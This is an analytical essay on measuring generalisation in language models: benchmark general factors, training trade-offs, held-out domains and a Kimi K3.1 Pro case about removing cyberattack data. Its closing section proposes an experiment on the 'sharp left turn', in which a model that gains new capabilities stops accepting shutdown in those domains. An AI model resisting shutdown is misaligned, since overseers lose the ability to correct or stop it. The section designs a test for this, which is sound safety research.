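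This component is only borderline larger than expected from random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could affect the size of either component. Because the second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, a high Claudiness score means that a model is weaker at vision and mathematics than its general level would suggest, not that training on agentic tasks made it worse at those skills.

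### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, then weakened as developers began to specialise and reasoning models appeared. The study covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but fewer than half of the possible scores were available. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. This is partly because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

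The evidence for a decline comes from splitting the models into periods and using four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

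The last row is the most striking but the least informative. Four models with random scores on four benchmarks would give a first component explaining roughly 60% to 65% of the variance on average, because so few models can't vary in many independent ways. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to test for a second factor. In the periods with enough models, no second factor passed the test.

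The fall from 92% to 80% rests on samples of eight and seven models. For any one pair of benchmarks, a change in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 between samples of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if the fall is real, the cause could be a narrower spread in general ability rather than specialisation. Suppose a score is the sum of a general part, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a part specific to the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 7. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 20²/(20² + 7²) = 0.89, and the first component of four benchmarks explains 92%. If the standard deviation of the general part is only 12 in the next group of models, the correlation falls to 0.75 and the share to 81%, although the models are no more specialised. Saturated tests could also have this effect by bringing the best models' scores closer together,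 and average scores on the five main benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods.

Krakauer also concludes that models trade some abilities for others once the general factor is removed. In the five-benchmark data, the average correlation between the scores was −0.24 after the first component was removed. But the arithmetic almost guarantees a negative average. If one subtracts each model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other. If the five remainders are equally variable, their average correlation is exactly −1/4. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative, such as +0.59 between MATH and the science test GPQA, but they come from only 19 models.

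A general factor still appears in newer data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings. All pairs of the 12 benchmarks were positively correlated, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Krakauer used different benchmarks and models, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show a trend.

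A single overall score still leaves out some information about a model's capabilities. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

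### Size, date and other common causes

A general factor could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Suppose that training on mathematics, coding and reading each improves only that subject. A developer with a larger budget can pay for more of all three kinds of training, so its models score higher on all three tests. The scores then correlate strongly across developers, even though training in one subject doesn't improve the others.

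Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that a better test would be to check whether an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for follows the general factor. One possible example comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who gave ten models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test from psychology in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be substantial, and low scores could reflect weak vision rather than weak reasoning.

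Several researchers have tried to remove the common causes they can measure. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor (R² = 0.505). After adjusting every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training methods.

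Kearns controlled for model size, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 19 subtasks of Big-Bench Hard. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance and correlated fairly closely with the number of parameters (R² = 0.474). Subtracting the score predicted from each model's size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for only part of the correlation. The rest could reflect differences in the amount or quality of training data, which parameter count doesn't capture, rather than a single ability.

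Kearns then built a statistical model meant to separate size from ability, in which size influences several abilities and these influence the scores. This produced two large factors instead of one dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A version without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The split is therefore more likely to come from the transformation both versions applied to the scores, which allows for guessing and S-shaped growth, than from removing size. Both large factors still correlated with size.

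### When a training step goes against the pattern

Two skills can correlate positively across models even if every training step improves one and worsens the other. Suppose four models of increasing size all receive the same mathematics training, which raises their mathematics scores by ten points and lowers their instruction-following scores by eight. If the larger models started with higher scores in both skills, the scores will still correlate positively after training.

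| Model | Mathematics, before | Instructions, before | Mathematics, after | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 70 | 62 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 90 | 72 |

The correlation between the two skills is 0.99 both before and after training, because adding or subtracting the same number for every model doesn't affect a correlation. If a leaderboard lists all eight versions, the correlation is still 0.88, because the differences in size are large enough to hide the trade-off.

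The pattern across models also wrongly predicts the effect of training. Before training, models that score ten points higher in mathematics tend to score about seven points higher in instruction following. If training followed this pattern, instruction following would rise by about seven points, but it actually falls by eight. Qwen3-14B-Base likewise got better at mathematics and worse at IFEval in one of the two reinforcement learning runs described earlier.

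Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found signs of such a trade-off as well as a strong general factor. They analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and estimated a general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark. General ability rose steadily with model size, while the ability specific to IFEval had no clear relationship with size. Instruction-tuned models scored much higher on the IFEval ability but lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories.

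The estimated IFEval gain is more stable than the MuSR loss, scoring 0.99 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardy and colleagues compared different models rather than the same models before and after tuning, so something else about the tuned models could explain the difference.

Leaderboards also include many models that are not independent of each other. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.916 between scores on 56 MMLU subjects across 4,272 models. About 98% of these models are community-made variants, mostly of a small set of closely related models. The models also range from 1 to 238 billion parameters, and this range in size would produce high correlations even if fine-tuning had no consistent effect.

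Researchers could use those variants for a more direct test by subtracting each starting model's scores from those of its variants and correlating the changes instead of the scores. If variants that gained more in mathematics also tended to gain more in coding, that would be evidence that gains spread during fine-tuning, although some developers may have trained on both subjects. In the invented example, this test would show the trade-off, because every change is +10 in one skill and −8 in the other.

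Correlations between abilities across finished models are useful for choosing among those models. If one model is much better at mathematics than another, it will probably be better at coding too, whether the cause is a shared ability or a larger training budget. But these correlations don't show whether more mathematics training will improve a particular model's coding. Finding that out requires comparing the trained model with its earlier version and with a copy trained on something else.

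## Whether the absence of losses shows a general gain

When a model improves a great deal at one task and gets no worse at others, this may not show that it has become more capable in general. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, to write interactive web applications. Its pass rate on their main benchmark rose from 26.85% to 41.25%. They suggest that the model acquired generalisable knowledge and skills, because some gains carried over to other tasks and it got no worse at any task they tested.

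### The case for the inference

The argument starts from the fact that a model's abilities share one set of weights. Rewarding a model for good web applications does nothing to protect its other skills. Earlier training has already tuned the weights for those skills, so most changes should make them worse. A large change that served only the target task should therefore cause losses somewhere. If sensitive tests find none, training has probably improved something the skills share, such as the habit of checking intermediate steps.

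This argument has some force when the model has changed a lot. Its weakness is that it assumes a narrow gain must disturb other abilities. In Shenfeld and colleagues' RL runs, scores on earlier abilities changed little, so the gains on the new tasks neither harmed those abilities nor spread to them. A robot-control model likewise kept nearly all of its ability to open and close drawers after learning to pick up a can.

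### Other explanations for finding no loss

The simplest alternative explanation for an absence of losses is that training changed the model very little, as often happens in RL. Researchers can check this by measuring the KL divergence between the original and trained models on off-target prompts. A stronger check is to train a second copy of the original model on something that can't help with other tasks, such as a long table of invented codes, until its outputs have changed just as much. If that copy also loses nothing, the absence of losses in the first copy isn't evidence of a general gain.

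Small changes to the model may not fully explain why RL spares other abilities. Huan and colleagues measured how far training on mathematics shifted Qwen3-14B-Base's average internal representations. On tests that need little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on thinking-mode solutions. Yet the average score on those tests rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL and fell to 21.1% after SFT. However, the KL divergence on such tasks was much smaller after RL, so whether RL changes the model much less than SFT depends on the measure used.

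Developers can also prevent losses by mixing old kinds of data into the training. Thinking Machines did this with chat data, which protected most of its model's instruction following but didn't make the model's knowledge of company documents any more general. To check whether the added data explains an absence of losses, researchers can repeat the training without it, or count only the tests that are unlike anything in the mixture.

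A large network may have spare capacity and store a new skill in parts that other skills hardly use. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate networks were the extreme case, since they avoided forgetting by sharing nothing. One way to check for spare capacity is to repeat the experiment with smaller models and see whether losses appear. Another check is to undo the weight changes that produced the gain on the target task. If the off-target gains come from a shared improvement, they should shrink too.

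The tests may be unable to detect a loss. Researchers can set a non-inferiority margin in advance, but they should also confirm that the tests detect real damage. They could do this by running the same tests on a copy of the model that they have deliberately harmed, for instance by training it with a high learning rate. Most of the off-target scores in Cheng and colleagues' tests fell after SFT, so those tests can detect losses.

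Finally, training may have improved elicitation on many tests, for instance by teaching a base model to answer in the expected form. This can hide a real loss, because if better formatting adds ten points and a weaker ability takes away eight, the score still rises by two. A useful control is to train a copy of the model with a reward for well-formed answers, whether or not they are correct. Gains on tests that training did not target are not evidence of better reasoning if they also appear in this copy.

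### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose that, before testing, a researcher thinks the gain could be general, narrow with little drift, or narrow with a lot of drift. The figures below are invented.

| Possibility | Probability before testing | Chance of no loss | Probability after finding no loss | Chance of gains on untrained tasks | Probability after finding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
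| General gain | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Narrow gain, little drift | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Narrow gain, much drift | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

After finding no loss, the researcher multiplies each possibility's starting probability by the chance of seeing no loss if that possibility were true. This gives 0.16, 0.40 and 0.06, which add up to 0.62. The probability of a general gain is then 0.16/0.62, or about 0.26, hardly more than before. Even if a narrow gain with much drift always caused a loss, finding none would raise the probability only to 0.29, because the researcher would expect the same result from a narrow gain with little drift as from a general one.

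The researcher also named some untrained tasks in advance, and the model improved on them. Multiplying again gives 0.128, 0.040 and 0.006, so the probability of a general gain rises to about 0.74. This assumes that gains and losses occur independently within each possibility. If the model had improved on the untrained tasks but got worse at something else, the probability would be 0.48. With neither gains nor losses on untrained tasks, it would be 0.07. In this example, gains on untrained tasks are much stronger evidence of a general gain than the absence of losses is.

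Finding no loss is more informative, and the original argument works best, when the researcher also knows that the model drifted a lot. Suppose half of all general gains involve much drift. The remaining possibilities then have weights of 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a general gain and 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 for a narrow one, so the probability of a general gain is 0.57.

The final probability depends heavily on how often a narrow gain would raise scores on the untrained tasks. If better formatting would raise them half the time, the probability is 0.36 instead of 0.74. Choosing the tasks afterwards has a similar effect, because with enough tasks some scores will rise by chance. After RL on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Gemma model gained 4.3 points on one programming test and 0.3 on another, but lost 3.4 on a third. Someone who chose one test afterwards could have reported that mathematics training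 helped programming, harmed it or made no difference.

### Why a loss does not rule out a general gain

A model's test score depends on its habits, such as how it formats answers, as well as its ability. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a set of questions and gives its answer in an acceptable form 95% of the time, so it scores 57%. If training raises the share it can work out to 70% but lowers the share in an acceptable form to 75%, its score falls to 52.5% even though its ability has improved.

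Habits like instruction following and calibration can decay because a reward for correct mathematics doesn't maintain them. The losses in Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model therefore don't invalidate the evidence that some of its gain spread to science and planning.

A loss counts more heavily against a general gain if the task relies on the ability that supposedly improved. If a researcher claims that mathematics training improved logical reasoning, a lower score on logic puzzles counts against that claim, but a lower score on a test of keeping to word limits does not. The evidence is stronger if the loss remains when the model gets clear instructions, worked examples and enough room to finish its answer.

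### Distant tasks

Gains on untrained tasks are weak evidence of generality if those tasks resemble the training task. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one of six social tasks, then tested it on all six. Training on Craigslist, a price-haggling task, raised the score on another haggling task, Marketplace, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But training on job interviews raised the other five scores by an average of only 0.026, and training on calendar scheduling caused large drops on Craigslist and job interviews. Someone who tested only the two haggling tasks might have concluded that the model had learned a broad social skill.

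A good off-target task differs from the training tasks in both content and format. For a model trained on competition problems with short numerical answers, one example could be repairing a large program over many steps. The two tasks have little in common on the surface, so shared facts or a learned answer format would not easily explain a gain on both.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers another reason to include tasks with many steps. A model compared transcripts of other models' work in one domain, and the researchers used its judgments to predict those models' ability in another. Transcripts of agentic work predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. The reverse did not hold, as predictions of coding ability from mathematics transcripts had 18 times the error of predictions from coding transcripts.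 These are comparisons between models, so they don't show the effects of training, but they suggest that mathematics results are a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent.

### Gains that grow with training

Researchers can also test the model at regular intervals during training, which is called a dose-response test after drug studies that compare different doses. If a shared ability is growing, scores on distant tasks should keep rising with the target score. If the model has only learned how to present its answers, scores on distant tasks are more likely to jump early and then level off.

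In the curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted to RL on mathematics, each doubling of training steps added about 5.4 points on the AIME24 competition problems, 4.3 on the planning test ACPBench and 1.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. In another fit, the model reached half of its eventual gain at step 77 on AIME24 and at step 137 on ACPBench. A quick improvement in answer format would not easily explain such a late gain in planning. However, the curves come from a single run and fit less closely outside mathematics, and formatting can also improve slowly.

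*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a much earlier jump. The researchers trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. RL used only terminal sessions, in which the agent types commands. Within 100 steps, the terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. The model also improved in the three domains left out of RL, by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in search and 5.0 in calls to software tools.

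The paper attributes the gains to RL reinforcing general knowledge of how environments behave. Its evidence is that terminal commands and tool calls differ in syntax and in the kinds of response they produce. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps and then stayed stable, and the starting model had no earlier training in predicting environments. Ten steps may have been enough to teach it to respond as a computer would, rather than as an assistant. Giving the starting model a few worked examples would help distinguish the two explanations. If the examples alone raised its search score by about 12 points, the training probably brought out knowledge the model already had.

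### Withheld domains

Another way to test generality is to keep a whole domain out of training and measure how much the model improves in it, but the result can depend heavily on the domain. In *When Domains Interact*, training on any subject raised mathematics scores, but only training on logic brought accuracy on the logic test to about 97%. Models trained on the other domains mostly levelled off at around 30%. Withholding only mathematics would therefore have suggested much broader transfer than withholding only logic.

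The paper suggests that logic problems were rare in pretraining, so the model needed to practise them directly. If so, transfer to a withheld domain may depend on how much the model already knows about it. Good results on familiar subjects could then come from better use of existing knowledge rather than from a general skill. Researchers should therefore withhold several domains, including some that the starting model handles badly even with the best prompts they can find.

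### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a much larger-scale example of a developer withholding part of a domain from training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in October 2026 as a further-trained version of its model Kimi K3. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%.

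Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security data from RL and mid-training, a stage that comes before most post-training, but kept general coding tasks. In each test task, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses.

Most of the improvement on this test apparently did not depend on the removed material. The score rose 57.2 points over K3 with that material and 47.7 points without it, so 83% of the rise remained. Moonshot had also found that this ability grew steadily as it increased post-training. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, reports that Moonshot attributes the ability to general skill at programming, finding errors and carrying out long sequences of actions.

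The further training as a whole clearly made the model much better at exploiting flaws, but this test provides little evidence of how much the removed data contributed. Constantin lists four scores on the test, including 85.7% for a DeepSeek model. They match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts than without them, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5 at best). The released model solved ten more tasks than K3, a difference that would be statistically significant whichever tasks changed (p = 0.03 at worst).

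The comparison with K3 has other problems as evidence of a general gain. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model received much more post-training, with RL on hundreds of kinds of task at once. The tasks included ordinary programming and debugging, which are similar to exploiting software flaws. The new model also started from K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned about security. More practice at long tasks may have helped the new model use that knowledge.

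K3's low score does not seem specific to Moonshot's test. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that British and American government evaluators had K3 attack a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that show how far the improvement spread.

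| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

No score fell, but that does not show a general gain, because most of the improvement was in tasks that require a long series of actions. The model improved by only two to five points on difficult questions. Gains were uneven even among the long tasks. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. Terminal-Bench limits the computing resources available for each task, so K3's 13% may partly mean that it worked badly within those limits.

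A better experiment would train three copies of K3 with the same amount of RL. One would practise every kind of task, another everything except security, and a third everything except security and programming. If the third copy also became much better at exploiting flaws, ordinary coding practice could not explain its gain. The researchers would also need a larger test and all three copies' scores on ordinary programming to show whether leaving out security had affected anything else.

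### Interpreting gains and losses together

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results. "No" in the loss column means the tests have ruled out an important loss.

| Target gain | Off-target gain | Off-target loss | Most likely interpretation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A general gain, if the tasks are distant from the training | Whether training on answer format alone gives the same gains |
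| Yes | Yes | Yes | A gain that spread, with side effects | Whether better prompts or light retraining reverse the loss |
| Yes | No | No | A narrow gain that left other abilities alone | Drift on off-target prompts, and more distant tasks |
| Yes | No | Yes | A narrow gain with a trade-off | Whether a gentler training recipe avoids the loss |
| No | Yes | No | Better elicitation, or a target test at its ceiling | A harder target test, and the starting model with better prompts |
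| No | Yes | Yes | A change of habits that suits some tests and not others | The failed answers |
| No | No | Yes | Forgetting without any benefit | The training data and learning rate |
| No | No | No | Training that changed little | Whether the model's outputs moved at all |

Researchers should report the size of each off-target gain and loss, because these can differ greatly. A model that gains 20 points on five distant tasks and loses two points on another belongs in the same row as one that gains two points and loses 20, but the first result is much stronger evidence of a general gain.

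### What a test of sudden generalisation would need to show

Soares's sharp left turn is a scenario in which a model's capabilities suddenly generalize but its alignment does not. To test for it, researchers would first need a model whose scores on several very different tasks, chosen in advance, rise together within a short stretch of training. They would have to test the model often enough to see when the rise begins.

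They would also need to measure partial progress, because all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. On a task with ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

A sudden rise could also come from elicitation, as it may have in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. To test this, the researchers should try to bring out the same abilities in the last copy saved before the rise, using better prompts, many attempts and light retraining. If this works, the model already had the abilities before the rise.

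For the alignment half of the experiment, researchers could test whether the model accepts shutdown, as in Soares's example. The model would have to do so reliably in its training domains before its capabilities rise. After the rise, researchers would test it in both those domains and the newly mastered ones. They should also test a copy that made an equally large but narrow gain, to check whether any failure comes from broader capabilities or just from more training.

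The result would support Soares's prediction if the model worked skilfully in the new domains but stopped accepting shutdown there, while the copy with the narrow gain still accepted it. The first model might still accept shutdown in every old domain, so researchers who looked for losses only on the original tests could miss the change.
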